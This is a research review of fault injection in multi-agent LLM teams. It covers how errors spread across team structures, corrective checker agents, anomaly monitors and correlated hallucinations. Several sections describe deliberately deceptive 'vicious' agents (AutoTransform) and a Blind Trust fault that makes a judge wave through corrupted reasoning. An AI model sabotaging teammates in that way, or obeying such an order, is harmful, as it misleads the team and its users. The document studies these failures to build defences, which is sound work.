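An error that enters at one agent may be weakened by each agent it passes through before it reaches the result. Yu and colleagues model this by measuring how much of a change in an agent's input reappears in its output, and combining these responses along the paths that messages take. In the simplest case, if a tester passes on half of a discrepancy and a reviewer passes on 40% of what the tester sends, then 20% of the coder's discrepancy reaches the result. The same discrepancy would shrink less if it entered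 at the reviewer. Their full model tracks four kinds of error, because one kind can turn into another. Across experimental conditions, its predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured spread of errors, compared with 0.47 for a regression that ignored the path. These figures concern changes in content, which don't always make the final answer wrong.

The timing of an error can matter as much as its route. Zhou and colleagues removed single messages at different stages of administrative tasks on a website. When the messages passed along a chain of DeepSeek agents, the team succeeded in 90.7% of runs after losing a request, 72.2% after losing an observation from the website, and none after losing the final handover of evidence. The agents could often look at the website again after losing an observation. Of 110 such runs, which included both the chain and a team with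 a supervisor, 82 received a later table of data, and 74 of these succeeded. The other 28 all failed. After the final handover, no agent consulted the website again.

A lost message differs from a false one because the recipient may notice that it is missing. The same reasoning should still apply to AutoInject. There is time for another look at the task after an error in an early draft, but not after an error just before delivery, and P_m does not distinguish between these cases.

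### Several faulty agents

Huang and colleagues also tested AgentVerse on the 50 mathematics questions with two faulty agents at the same time. The Planner sets the approach, the Solver works out the answer, and the Critic checks it.

| Faulty agents | Score with AutoInject | Questions solved | Score with AutoTransform | Questions solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 14 | 28 | 14 |
| Solver | 20 | 10 | 16 | 8 |
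| Solver and Critic | 14 | 7 | 14 | 7 |
| Solver and Planner | 12 | 6 | 2 | 1 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that planners matter most when several agents are faulty. The difference between a faulty Planner and a faulty Critic is one question with AutoInject, which establishes nothing, and six with AutoTransform, which is much stronger evidence. But AutoTransform is designed to produce errors that teammates won't notice, so this result shows how much damage a deceptive planner can do, and a careless one may do far less. Huang and colleagues also didn't report results with only the Planner or only the Critic faulty, so readers can't separate the damage each does alone from the damage of the combination.

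Models of several errors commonly let each one multiply the chance of success by the same factor. *Multi-Agent Debate with Memory Masking* (2026) assumes that a debating agent with N wrong messages in its memory answers correctly with probability e^(−αN), where the constant α sets how harmful each message is. This model can be applied loosely to AgentVerse, where one faulty agent cuts the score from 28 to 20, a factor of 0.71, so two should leave about 14.3. The actual scores were 14 and 12. This is a good match and agrees with Xu and colleagues' finding that losses from weak members roughly multiply, but with so few questions it would also be hard to rule out a drop of four points for each faulty agent added after the first.

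### When added errors raise the score

Injected errors occasionally improved a team's result. In the code scores by error rate and type, three of 54 comparisons with a clean team showed a gain. MetaGPT solved four more problems with P_m and P_e both at 0.2, and one more with P_m at 0.2 and P_e at 0.6. MAD solved eight more with syntactic errors.

The first version of the paper also reports gains for MAD with AutoInject on every task, although in the code scores above MAD gained only with syntactic errors. The gains it reports for two other systems look unreliable. Huang and colleagues give the same rise, from 43.8% to 49.5%, for Camel's text-evaluation score and AgentVerse's translation score, which suggests a copying mistake. No whole number of correct verdicts out of 80 gives 49.5%, and a translation score of 43.8 would be far below the teams' average of about 70.

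Huang and colleagues propose two mechanisms. In *double checking*, a teammate notices an obvious injected error and asks for a correction, and the agent correcting it also fixes older mistakes. In their example, a complaint about the error injected into Camel's Fibonacci function also led the agent to correct the value for n = 1.

The example illustrates the mechanism, but the score probably did not rise in this case. The function's loop returns 34 as the tenth Fibonacci number instead of 55, and Huang and colleagues show no repair to it. Unless the agent also changed the loop, the function would still fail any reasonable test. If a second look helps, a team can ask for one without injecting errors.

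In *divergent thinking*, a large error disturbs a debate that has become repetitive because all the debaters run on the same model. The newer *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) supports the premise that debates can settle on the wrong answer. In its experiments, debate consistently increased the share of questions on which all three agents agreed on a wrong answer. Debate raised accuracy over an initial vote by only about one percentage point with Qwen and Gemma models, and the gain with Llama was inconclusive.

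In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), debates that ended after one round were right 82% of the time, and longer ones 46%. Some of the long debates may have stalled, but hard questions would also take more rounds and produce more wrong answers. Camel's failed conversations were likewise longer than its successful ones. Neither paper's result shows that a disturbance would help. MAD's gain on code is also poor evidence that it would, because the gain came from syntactic errors, and an error such as a missing colon gives a debater no new idea about how to solve the problem.

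Chance is a plausible alternative to both mechanisms. MAD had a net gain of eight problems, but the published totals don't show how many it gained and lost. Gaining eight and losing none would be convincing (p = 0.008 in McNemar's test), but gaining 14 and losing 6 would not (p = 0.12). MAD's gain is also the largest among 54 comparisons, and the largest of many is often partly luck. MetaGPT's net gain of four problems wouldn't be significant even if it had lost none.

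Repeating the runs with new random draws would help separate these explanations. If double checking is responsible, the gains should keep appearing on problems where the agent's own draft was wrong, and the logs should show a complaint about the injected error before the older mistake disappears. If the gains come from chance, they would mostly appear on different problems each time.

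## Which team structures withstand a faulty member

In Huang and colleagues' experiments with one faulty agent per team, hierarchical teams lost an average of 5.5 points, flat teams 10.5 and linear teams 23.7. This ranking is the paper's main result and the reason it recommends hierarchical teams.

The averages pool two models and two kinds of fault. Half of each figure comes from AutoTransform, a poor model of ordinary mistakes. These are the points lost under each method:

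| | Linear | Flat | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoInject, GPT-3.5 | 17.35 | 14.12 | 4.88 |
| AutoInject, GPT-4o | 23.04 | 7.01 | 3.78 |
| **AutoInject, average** | **20.2** | **10.6** | **4.3** |
| AutoTransform, GPT-3.5 | 17.38 | 10.44 | 6.43 |
| AutoTransform, GPT-4o | 37.10 | 10.60 | 6.96 |
| **AutoTransform, average** | **27.2** | **10.5** | **6.7** |

The order is the same in every row, so the ranking doesn't depend on AutoTransform, although AutoTransform widens the gap between linear teams and the rest. (The paper's conclusion also gives losses of 12.1% and 9.2% for hierarchical teams. Those are the GPT-3.5 losses as shares of the clean score of 53.00, so they can't be compared with the 5.5 points.)

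### Two systems per structure

One of the two linear systems and one of the two flat ones handle only code, and the published averages match a calculation in which every pairing of a system with a task counts once. Code then supplies two of the five scores behind each linear or flat average, but only two of the eight behind each hierarchical one. Since errors do the most damage in code, this weighting favours the hierarchical teams. For GPT-3.5 under AutoInject, the published scores contain enough detail to undo it:

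| Points lost | Linear | Flat | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 29.3 | 31.7 | 15.9 |
| Average of the other three tasks | 9.4 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| All four tasks, weighted equally | 14.4 | 9.7 | 4.9 |

The ranking stays the same, but the gap between hierarchical and flat teams shrinks from 9.2 points to 4.9. On code, flat teams do slightly worse than linear ones. Linear teams rank last overall only because of the other three tasks, where MetaGPT is the only linear system.

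The two hierarchical systems also differ from each other. On code, MAD lost 8.5 points and AgentVerse lost 23.2, the same as the linear MetaGPT. AgentVerse started higher, so its relative loss was 32%, compared with MetaGPT's 46%. The difference between MAD and AgentVerse is larger than the difference between the hierarchical and linear averages. With two systems per structure, it's hard to tell whether hierarchy protects a team or MAD has some other advantage.

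Results with other models support ranking hierarchical teams first, but not the order of flat and linear teams. With Llama-3.1-70B, hierarchical teams again lost the least performance, but flat teams lost more than linear ones under AutoInject. With o1-mini on the mathematics questions, the largest loss was 64 points for a linear team and 18 for the hierarchical team.

### Changing only the links

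A better test of structure keeps the agents the same and changes only the links between them. Huang and colleagues built two four-agent teams on GPT-3.5 for the 50 mathematics questions. In the *star*, a leader coordinates three workers. In the *complete graph*, every agent exchanges answers with all the others.

| Questions solved | Clean | AutoTransform | AutoInject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 18 | 15 | 14 |
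| Complete graph | 14 | 10 | 8 |

The paper concludes that a single leader (the star) limits the spread of errors and that discussion among equals (the complete graph) amplifies it. But under AutoInject the star lost four questions and the complete graph lost six, so the evidence for a difference in resilience is only two questions. Under AutoTransform it is one. The star already had most of its lead without injected errors. The paper also doesn't specify whether the faulty agent was the leader or a worker, which matters a great deal because everything in a star passes through the leader.

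In a larger experiment of this kind, the chain did best. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, gave six GPT-3.5 agents fixed roles and 500 multiple-choice questions that the team normally answered correctly. They started with a fully connected team and removed links at random until only a chain remained. At each stage, they changed one agent's instructions so that it gave a wrong answer, and counted how often the team's answer became wrong.

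The fully connected team was the most vulnerable and the chain the least, with a score up to 19% lower on Shen and colleagues' measure of error spread. The measure gives less weight to agents with more links, so it understates the spread in the fully connected team. Without this weighting, the chain's rate of spoiled answers is at most about half that of the fully connected team. Links also spread correct information. When Shen and colleagues gave one agent the correct answer to a question the team normally got wrong, the fully connected team made the most use of it. Overall accuracy was highest with a moderate number of links.

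A chain is the best structure in this experiment, though the worst in the six-system comparison, because every agent here receives the original question along with its neighbour's answer and can work out the answer afresh. A tester at the end of a software chain, by contrast, usually has only one program to test.

More links did help in a third experiment. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ResMAS*, tested a very simple fault, in which every agent has a probability p of giving a random answer in each round of discussion. After three rounds the team takes a majority vote. They define resilience as

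R = (1 / F(0)) × ∫₀¹ F(p) dp,

where F(p) is the team's accuracy at error rate p. A team with R = 0.8 keeps 80% of its clean accuracy on average over all error rates. Across 30 randomly generated teams that had to name valid chess moves, resilience generally rose with the number of agents and with the number of links.

This is consistent with the finding about the chain because the faults are different. If one agent keeps giving the same wrong answer, every extra link spreads that answer to another agent. Random wrong answers seldom agree with one another, while right answers always do, so an extra link is more likely to bring an agent something useful.

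### Prompts and the position of the fault

The *ResMAS* experiments also show how easily the effect of prompts can be mistaken for the effect of team structure. With the number of agents and links fixed, using GPT-4o once to refine each agent's prompt raised resilience considerably. Rearranging the links while keeping the prompts the same also raised it.

For teams of ten agents with ten links, working on hard mathematics problems, a method that optimised only the links reached a resilience of 0.490, while one that optimised only the prompts, on a random graph, reached 0.785. Part of that gap comes from the graphs, because the method that optimised links left some agents unconnected. On chess, that method did better than optimising prompts (0.707 against 0.661). Optimising both links and prompts gave 0.813 on mathematics, with a prompt that told agents to be wary of misleading information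 from others.

The six-system comparison does not control for differences in prompts. MetaGPT, Camel and MAD each come with their own, and a judge choosing between two opposing arguments presumably has more reason to doubt a message than a tester who expects working code.

The systems also differ in the faulty agent's role. In MAD, the faulty debater has an opponent working on the same question, whereas in Camel and MetaGPT no other agent does the faulty agent's job. The ranking therefore reflects the combined effect of team structure, prompts, tools and the faulty agent's role.

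### Where flat teams did best

In the communication-fault study by Zhou and colleagues, flat teams completed 53.0% of their tasks with a fault injected, compared with 3.3% for sequential (linear) teams and 3.2% for hierarchical ones. The study covers more than 29,000 runs on 100 tasks from five areas, with DeepSeek V4 Flash and two Qwen models.

Two of the three labels mean something different here from what they mean in the six-system comparison:

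- **Sequential**: a planner passes a request to a worker, the worker passes its evidence to a verifier, and the verifier reports to an agent that makes the final decision.
- **Hierarchical**: a supervisor delegates the task to a worker, receives the worker's evidence, checks it and decides.
- **Flat**: the sequential chain, plus a direct branch that carries a copy of the worker's evidence to the deciding agent.

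The flat team is a chain with a spare path, not a group of equals who talk in both directions. The hierarchical team has only one worker, so its supervisor never sees two versions of an answer, whereas the judge in MAD does.

Zhou and colleagues injected faults at three points: the request to the worker, the observation that comes back from a website or tool, and the handover of the worker's evidence. They left the initial assignment of the task alone, because a fault there can stop the team from starting at all. The flat team's advantage depends almost entirely on which point the fault hits:

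| Fault | Flat compared with sequential | Flat compared with hierarchical |
|---|---|---|
| Request lost | Within 0.5 points | Within 0.5 points |
| Observation lost | Within 0.7 points | Within 0.7 points |
| Observation corrupted | Within 0.3 points | Within 0.3 points |
| Evidence lost at handover | 66.5 points better | 66.6 points better |
| Evidence corrupted at handover | 42.3 points better | 41.3 points better |

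The spare path carries a copy of the worker's evidence, made before any fault is injected into the handover. If the handover fails, the deciding agent still has the original evidence. But if the request or the observation fails, the evidence is missing or wrong before it is copied, so the copy is too.

Five of the six fault conditions in the main experiment affect the handover, the only place where the spare path helps. This choice accounts for much of the gap between 53.0% and 3.3%. If lost messages were spread equally over the three places, the flat team's advantage for that fault would average about 22 percentage points instead of 66.5.

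A smaller test isolates the cause. When only the handover was corrupted, the flat team succeeded in all 18 runs and the sequential team in none. When the corruption also reached the flat team's spare path, it too failed all 18 runs.

The flat team's spare path made much more difference than a better model. Across 1,408 matched cases, switching to the flat team fixed 19.3% to 27.0% of the failures, while switching models fixed 0.2% to 4.5%.

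The spare path mainly prevents failures that somebody would have noticed. Flat teams failed far less often than sequential ones but failed silently in nearly as many runs (16.6% against 17.6%), so silent failures made up 51.6% of flat teams' failures and 18.6% of sequential teams' failures. Among all failures with complete detection records, 20.7% were silent. The share was 76.2% when part of the content was missing, 26.3% when the content was corrupted, and zero when the evidence arrived too late or not at all.

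These results describe teams with a faulty connection and don't directly apply to teams with a faulty member. If the worker makes the mistake, both paths deliver it, and the deciding agent is no better informed than in a chain. I expect the flat team would lose almost all of its advantage if AutoInject corrupted the worker's evidence before the paths divide.

### Loops of review

Jia and colleagues used MAS-FIRE's three methods (edited prompts, rewritten responses and rerouted messages) to inject 15 types of fault, ranging from hallucinated facts and impossible plans to contradictory instructions and endlessly repeated messages. They tested three systems, each with GPT-5 and with the weaker DeepSeek-V3:

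| System | Tasks | Clean success, GPT-5 | Clean success, DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | 164 programming problems (HumanEval) | 99.0% | 89.0% |
| Table-Critic | 400 questions about tables | 87.0% | 78.3% |
| Camel | 251 purchases in a simulated web shop | 37.8% | 33.0% |

In Table-Critic, a generator answers the question, a judge checks the reasoning, and a refiner corrects any mistake the judge finds. The check can then be repeated. The robustness score is the share of tasks the system solves without the fault that it still solves with the fault, or 100% minus the clean-conditional loss.

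According to the abstract, such loops neutralise over 40% of the faults that cause linear workflows to collapse. The figure appears to come from planning faults, where MetaGPT's score fell as low as 43.8% and Table-Critic's stayed above 89%. If so, it is a gap of about 45 percentage points between two systems' scores, not a share of faults. MetaGPT also wrote programs, while Table-Critic answered questions about tables. A bad plan may do more harm to the first task than to the second, so the gap can't be attributed to the loop alone.

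The loop also helped when an agent's role was ambiguous. Table-Critic scored 91.1% with DeepSeek-V3 and 79.3% with GPT-5, while MetaGPT scored between 24% and 32%. The loop helped much less when the user's instructions were contradictory or vague. Table-Critic scored between 16.7% and 40.5%, and MetaGPT scored at most 13.7%. A judge that reads the same flawed instructions as the generator has little to check the answer against.

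MetaGPT, a linear system, kept more than 90% of its successes when critical information was removed, while Camel kept about 67%. Jia and colleagues attribute this to MetaGPT's shared message pool, where later agents can look up what an earlier message left out. The six-system comparison used direct messages without broadcasting, so MetaGPT may have lacked this protection there.

The labels are also inconsistent here. Jia and colleagues describe MetaGPT as both a hierarchical organisation and a linear pipeline. They describe Camel as linear, although it represents the flat structure in the six-system comparison.

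Stronger models were not always more robust. With hallucinated facts in MetaGPT, GPT-5 scored 45.3% and DeepSeek-V3 23.3%. But the order reversed under a fault called Blind Trust, which instructs Table-Critic's judge to accept everything the generator writes and then puts errors into the generator's reasoning. GPT-5 followed the instruction and scored 6.3%. DeepSeek-V3 often ignored it and checked the reasoning, and scored 70.6%. MetaGPT and Camel scored zero. Both versions of Table-Critic had the review loop, but it protected the team only when the judge checked the reasoning.

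### Another source for the agent that decides

The disagreement over structures largely disappears when teams are compared by whether the deciding agent has access to the information from a source that the fault didn't reach.

| Team | Label | What the fault damaged | Other source for the deciding agent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAD | Hierarchical | One debater's messages | The other debater's answer | Lost 14% of its clean code score |
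| AgentVerse | Hierarchical | The only solver's messages | Its own understanding of the task | Lost 32% |
| MetaGPT, direct messages | Linear | The only engineer's messages | Its own understanding of the task | Lost 46% |
| Supervisor and worker | Hierarchical | Mostly evidence at the handover | None | 3.2% success |
| Chain with a spare path | Flat | Mostly evidence at the handover | An undamaged copy | 53.0% success |
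| MetaGPT, message pool | Linear | Critical information | The shared record | Kept over 90% of successes |

The results come from different tasks and measures, so only neighbouring rows from the same study can be compared. Still, teams with another source did well under all three labels. The two hierarchical teams without a second worker did much worse than MAD or the chain with a spare path.

Huang and colleagues attribute the resilience of hierarchical teams to a higher-level agent that sees several versions of an answer from agents doing the same job. This is an argument for giving two agents the same job. They also say that flat teams suffer from indecision and linear teams from poor oversight, but these ideas come from human organisations, and the experiments don't test them.

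A second source helps only if the deciding agent makes use of it. Let a be the probability that the second source is right when the first is wrong, and s the probability that the deciding agent then prefers the second. The team recovers from the error with probability

a × s.

If a second coder is right 60% of the time and the tester picks the right version in 80% of disagreements, the team recovers from 48% of the first coder's errors. If the second version is instead copied from the first after the error, it cannot be right, however carefully the tester compares the two. The team also fails to recover if a judge obeys an order to trust the generator, because the judge then never picks the correct alternative, even when other evidence supports it. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) reports no error correction among agents that worked without checking one another, and credits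 an orchestrator's cross-checks, or debate among peers, with catching errors.

The formula may also explain why a spare path helped the chain less when evidence was corrupted than when it was lost. When one copy is corrupted, the deciding agent receives two versions and can pick the wrong one, whereas a lost copy leaves the agent with only the good one.

Random error injection probably makes a team structure look better than it would be in practice, because natural errors cluster on hard tasks, where a second agent running on the same model is likely to fail too. An error in a source that both agents read would also reach both.

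An experiment could separate the effect of a leader from that of a second source by testing four teams with the same model, the same prompts as far as possible, and the same corrupted coder:

| | One coder | Two coders working independently |
|---|---|---|
| **Chain** | The tester receives one program | The tester receives two programs |
| **Team with a leader** | The leader receives one program | The leader receives two programs |

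If hierarchy itself protects the team, the teams in the bottom row should lose less than those in the top row. If the second coder protects it, the teams in the right-hand column should lose less than those in the left, and a chain with two coders should do better than a leader with one. None of the studies described here made this comparison. It would also require testing all four teams without injected errors, since a second coder is likely to raise the score even when nobody is faulty.

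## Using injected errors to test corrective measures

Researchers who can make a team fail on demand can also test the measures meant to prevent the failure. Huang and colleagues added two such measures to the GPT-3.5 versions of Self-collaboration (linear) and Camel (flat), and reran both teams on the HumanEval programming problems:

- **The Challenger** is an addition to each agent's instructions. Before starting its own work, the agent judges whether the message it has received is "safe" or "unsafe". Teammates running on the same model often have the knowledge to question one another's work, but their roles don't ask them to.
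- **The Inspector** is an extra agent that intercepts every message, reads it along with the conversation so far, and either passes it on or rewrites it.

This table gives the scores, with the share of the lost points that each measure recovered in brackets:

| | No measure | Challenger | Inspector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-collaboration, clean | 76.2 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
| Self-collaboration, AutoTransform | 43.3 | 70.7 (83%) | 74.4 (95%) | 75.0 (96%) |
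| Self-collaboration, AutoInject | 40.9 | 72.0 (88%) | 67.7 (76%) | 73.8 (93%) |
| Camel, clean | 62.2 | 62.2 | 61.0 | 63.8 |
| Camel, AutoTransform | 32.5 | 43.5 (37%) | 41.8 (31%) | 48.7 (55%) |
| Camel, AutoInject | 29.3 | 40.2 (33%) | 44.2 (45%) | 48.6 (59%) |

The 96.4% recovery that the paper's abstract highlights comes from Self-collaboration under AutoTransform, so it doesn't measure recovery from random error. The corresponding figure for AutoInject is slightly lower:

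(73.8 − 40.9) / (76.2 − 40.9) = 32.9 / 35.3 = 93.2%.

The abstract also calls the 96.4% a share of errors, but it is a share of lost points.

Huang and colleagues' claim that the measures restore nearly all of the lost performance holds for Self-collaboration but not for Camel, which regained only a little over half. The difference may come from who delivers the final code. In Self-collaboration the tester does, so a tester that suspects an error may be able to fix the program directly. Camel's user agent has to send the work back to the assistant, which is the faulty agent.

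### What happened on clean runs

The clean runs also test the two measures on natural errors, because GPT-3.5 teams fail many problems without any injection. Self-collaboration failed 39 of the 164 problems without the measures and 38 with both. Under AutoInject, the same two measures recovered 54 of the 58 problems that the team had lost to injected errors. Camel failed 62 problems in its clean runs, and the measures raised its score by only 1.6 points, or two to three problems.

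This contrast is the paper's best evidence that recovery from injected errors is a poor predictor of recovery from natural ones. Injected errors do most of their damage on problems the team can solve, so the checker can find the correct program. Natural failures are concentrated in hard problems, where a checker running on the same model is also weak.

The Challenger alone lowered Self-collaboration's clean score from 76.2 to 74.6, again a difference of two or three problems. (Neither 74.6 nor 76.4 corresponds to a whole number of problems out of 164, so some of these scores may be averages over several runs.) The drop could easily be chance, since even three problems lost and none gained would give a p-value of 0.25. False alarms may still have been common, because an agent can reject a correct program and receive another correct one, which wastes two messages but leaves the score unchanged.

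### Checkers that expect a saboteur

In the main experiments, the other agents were not told that one of them was faulty, but the Challenger and Inspector instructions disclose this. The Challenger's instruction warns that a "vicious agent" will deliberately produce wrong results. The Inspector plays a police officer who must decide whether a message contains "deliberate errors". AutoTransform's instruction also asks for a "vicious agent", so the Challenger's warning describes almost exactly the kind of agent that AutoTransform creates.

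The warning gives a checker a reason to look harder, and it was justified in every faulty run. People running an ordinary team don't know whether a member is faulty. They could leave the warning in place permanently, and the clean scores suggest that this would do GPT-3.5 teams little harm. But the warning would usually be untrue, and a model that responds more strongly to it might reject more good work.

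The wording of the instructions also fits accidental errors poorly. The Challenger must answer "unsafe" to deliberate errors and "safe" to a message without errors, so neither answer covers an accidental error. The Inspector must answer "safe" whenever it finds no deliberate errors, so if it followed this literally, it would approve messages that contained only accidental ones. GPT-3.5 evidently didn't follow the instructions so strictly, because both measures worked well against AutoInject in Self-collaboration. However, AutoInject's errors can look deliberate, because a single wrong line in an otherwise consistent program resembles tampering.

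Huang and colleagues didn't test either measure without the warning, so nobody can tell how much of the recovery depended on it.

### False alarms and cost

A checker's value depends heavily on how often errors occur. At AutoInject's default setting, every message from the faulty agent is wrong, so about half of all messages in Camel are wrong. Natural error rates are usually lower. *MAADBench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting anomalies in agent teams, lists overall anomaly rates from 7.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 30.4% for DeepSeek-R1.

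Suppose a checker flags 80% of wrong messages and 10% of correct ones. Half of the errors it flags end up repaired, and one in five false alarms turns a correct message into a wrong one. Here is what happens to 1,000 messages:

| Wrong messages | True alarms | False alarms | Errors repaired | Correct messages spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 50 | 200 | 10 |
| 200 | 160 | 80 | 80 | 16 |
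| 80 | 64 | 92 | 32 | 18 |
| 10 | 8 | 99 | 4 | 20 |
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 20 |

With these numbers, the checker does more harm than good when fewer than about 5% of messages are wrong, which a test at the default setting would not show.

Two of the assumptions are close to measured values. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) examined ten command-line agents that check their own results. On average, the agents signaled no error for correct work 90.25% of the time, and they repaired only about half of the errors they detected.

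Checking also uses tokens, the units of text that providers charge for. Suppose a Camel conversation has nine rounds, or 18 messages of equal length, and each agent rereads the whole conversation before it writes. The agents then read 0 + 1 + … + 17 = 153 messages. The Inspector reads each new message along with everything before it, which adds 1 + 2 + … + 18 = 171. So the Inspector more than doubles the text the models read. Huang and colleagues report neither this increase nor the number of false alarms. A team could use the same tokens for a second independent attempt, which might help just as much.

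### Later methods and natural errors

Newer methods try to intervene only where something looks wrong. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe one such method, MASC, in *Metacognitive Self-Correction for Multi-Agent System via Prototype-Guided Next-Execution Reconstruction*. It learns from normal runs to predict a numerical representation of the next message. If the actual message is too far from the prediction, or from a learned average of normal messages, a correction agent rewrites it before other agents read it. Training requires no error labels, and MASC doesn't assume that a culprit exists.

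Injection plays only a small part in the paper. The motivation for the method is a test in which an instruction forced one randomly chosen agent to mislead its team, which lowered accuracy by up to 51.9 points. The main experiments use errors that agents made without injection. On the hand-labelled failures of Who&When, MASC identified the exact wrong step only 21% to 22% of the time without access to the right answer. It raised the accuracy of four kinds of GPT-4o-mini team on six ordinary benchmarks by a modest average of about 1.4 points. (The paper prints 1.29%, but the gains in its table average 1.39.)

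The same experiments show what a poor detector can do. Shen, Zhang and colleagues kept the correction step and swapped the detector, using three kinds of team on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

| Detector | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.10% |
| MASC | 89.56% |
| Classifier built on BERT, a small language model | 87.59% |
| Classifier built on a large language model | 86.25% |
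| GPT-4o-mini judging step by step | 86.24% |

Two of the four detectors made the teams perform slightly worse than they did with no correction. This is probably because correct steps were rewritten needlessly, although the paper doesn't count false alarms here.

In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) built lightweight statistical monitors that performed very differently on injected and natural failures. The monitors learn from healthy runs of tool-using agents, and Dubey tested them by injecting loops, cascades of tool errors, drift from the goal and corrupted content. The main monitor caught between 48% and 100% of the injected loops, depending on the dataset. On natural failures, monitors applied without recalibration caught one of three fabrications and ranked failed runs no better than chance. Even a monitor calibrated at the matching temperature raised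 false alarms on 36% of healthy runs.

A much simpler check uses the tool results an agent received to recompute the total it reported. In a direct comparison, this check caught 60% of failures with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs, while the monitor caught 54% and raised false alarms on 17%. The check works only where a program can recompute the answer, but it doesn't depend on assumptions about what errors look like.

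Dubey also tested repair by restarting each flagged run from its last fact-gathering step. This recovered 45% of failures and used about one extra model call per run. Simply trying again recovered 16%, so about a third of the apparent success did not depend on diagnosis. Huang and colleagues did not include a simple retry as a control.

Yu and colleagues use their model of how errors spread to choose which agent to correct. They pick the one whose work has deteriorated most after accounting for the influence of the agents before it, then give it documents retrieved using the original question. Compared with the same teams without retrieval, accuracy rose by an average of 19 percentage points, and token use rose by 16%. The accuracy gain includes the benefit of the documents, so it doesn't measure how much the choice of agent mattered.

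For Kong and colleagues, too, training on injected errors helped a model find injected errors far more than natural ones. One reason why this gap keeps appearing may be that a checker often shares the weaknesses of the agents it checks. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) simulates this with workers who vote on each case. In 90% of cases each worker errs 20% of the time, but in the other 10% a shared failure raises this to 80%. The majority is then wrong in 11.57% of all cases. Now add a verifier that errs in 2% of ordinary cases and in every case with a shared failure. If it checks everything, the error rate is

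0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 1 = 11.8%,

slightly worse than no checking at all. AutoInject's errors enter from outside, whether or not the checker would have made the same mistake, so a test with AutoInject mostly misses this problem.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses AI-assisted annotation to analyse 95 failed runs of agent teams in which the errors arose naturally. In a third of them, an agent detected the fault, but the response never removed it. Since the collection contains only failures, it leaves out every team that corrected its error, so it can't show how often detecting an error leads to correcting it.

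### A fairer test

A researcher who wants to know whether a corrective measure helps against accidents could proceed like this:

1. **Don't warn the checker.** Ask it to look for errors of any kind, without mentioning a faulty member. Run the warned version as well, and the difference will show what the warning contributes.
2. **Use several error rates, including zero.** Message error rates of 0, 0.05, 0.2 and 1.0 would cover the range from a sound agent to a hopeless one. The run at zero shows what the measure costs when nothing has been injected.
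3. **Test on unfamiliar errors.** Settle the checker's instructions and thresholds on one kind of error, then test it on another, and on the natural errors of a weaker model. In *DIASENTINEL* (2026), a system that screens for diabetes risk, a verification agent caught all 12 injected errors, but its developers had constructed those errors for the very checks under test.
4. **Pair every corrupted message with its original.** *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) does this with records of agents' actions, reports detection and false-alarm rates separately, and counts an abstention as an error on either side. The number of pairs matters too. DIASENTINEL raised no false alarms on 12 clean cases, but a checker with a false-alarm rate of 20% would manage that 7% of the time.
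5. **Give a control team the same budget.** Let it spend the extra tokens on a plain retry.
6. **Score objections correctly.** A measure that works makes agents talk about errors, and an automatic judge may mistake this for repeating them. In one travel-planning team with injected errors, as *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) found, a judge counted agents' reports of a teammate's mistake as hallucinations of their own.
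7. **Report each stage.** Give the shares of errors detected and repaired, the share of correct messages flagged and spoiled, the tokens used and the final score.

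## What injected errors say about an agent that hallucinates

A language model hallucinates when it states as fact something that neither its input nor any other evidence supports. A coding agent might call a library function that doesn't exist, or a research agent might give a date that appears in none of its documents. This definition excludes slips, such as a loop that starts one step too late, and false information that somebody else gave the agent. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) separates intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the input, from extrinsic ones, which no verifiable evidence supports. A teammate can catch an intrinsic hallucination by rereading the input, but catching an extrinsic one takes outside knowledge.

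A team that copes with AutoInject's errors won't necessarily cope with hallucinations. Unlike injected errors, hallucinations may be shared by teammates built on the same model. They are also more common on hard questions and come with reasoning that supports them, and the agent may repeat them when someone objects.

### Teammates that make the same mistake

Suppose three agents answer yes-or-no questions, each agent is wrong on 20% of them, and the majority decides. If the agents err independently, the team is wrong whenever two or three of them are:

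3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104, or 10.4%.

Suppose that each agent is still wrong 20% of the time, but all the errors fall on the harder half of the questions, where each agent is wrong 40% of the time. The team then errs on 35.2% of the hard half and never on the easy half, so its overall error rate is 17.6%. If all three agents always err on the same questions, the vote corrects nothing and the team errs on 20%.

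A researcher could test these teams by picking questions at random and forcing one agent to answer them wrongly. The team still gets such a question right if both of the other agents do. This is how often the others outvote the agent's injected errors, compared with the errors it makes by itself:

| How the agents' own errors fall | Team's error rate | Injected errors outvoted | Natural errors outvoted |
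|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 10.4% | 64% | 64% |
| All on the harder half | 17.6% | 68% | 36% |
| Always on the same questions | 20.0% | 80% | 0% |

The third team does best against injected errors, even though its vote corrects no natural ones. Its two sound agents outvote an injected error on every question they can answer, but whenever their teammate errs naturally, they are wrong too. A small loss under injection can therefore mean either that teammates check one another well or that they only ever fail together. In this example, running one agent alone without injected errors distinguishes the two cases, because the third team scores no better than any of its members.

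Agents can fail on the same questions because the questions are hard for all of them or because they have learned the same falsehood. When a question has more than two possible answers, agents that don't know the right one will often give different wrong answers, and the split vote is at least a sign that the result may be wrong. Agents that share a misconception give the same wrong answer, and their majority makes it look reliable.

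*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models give the same answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. It excludes questions that both get right, so two models don't look similar just because both are accurate. On a question with four options, two models that each picked a wrong answer at random would agree a third of the time. The paper finds that models' errors are correlated, and substantially more so when the models are individually accurate, come from the same developer or share a base architecture.

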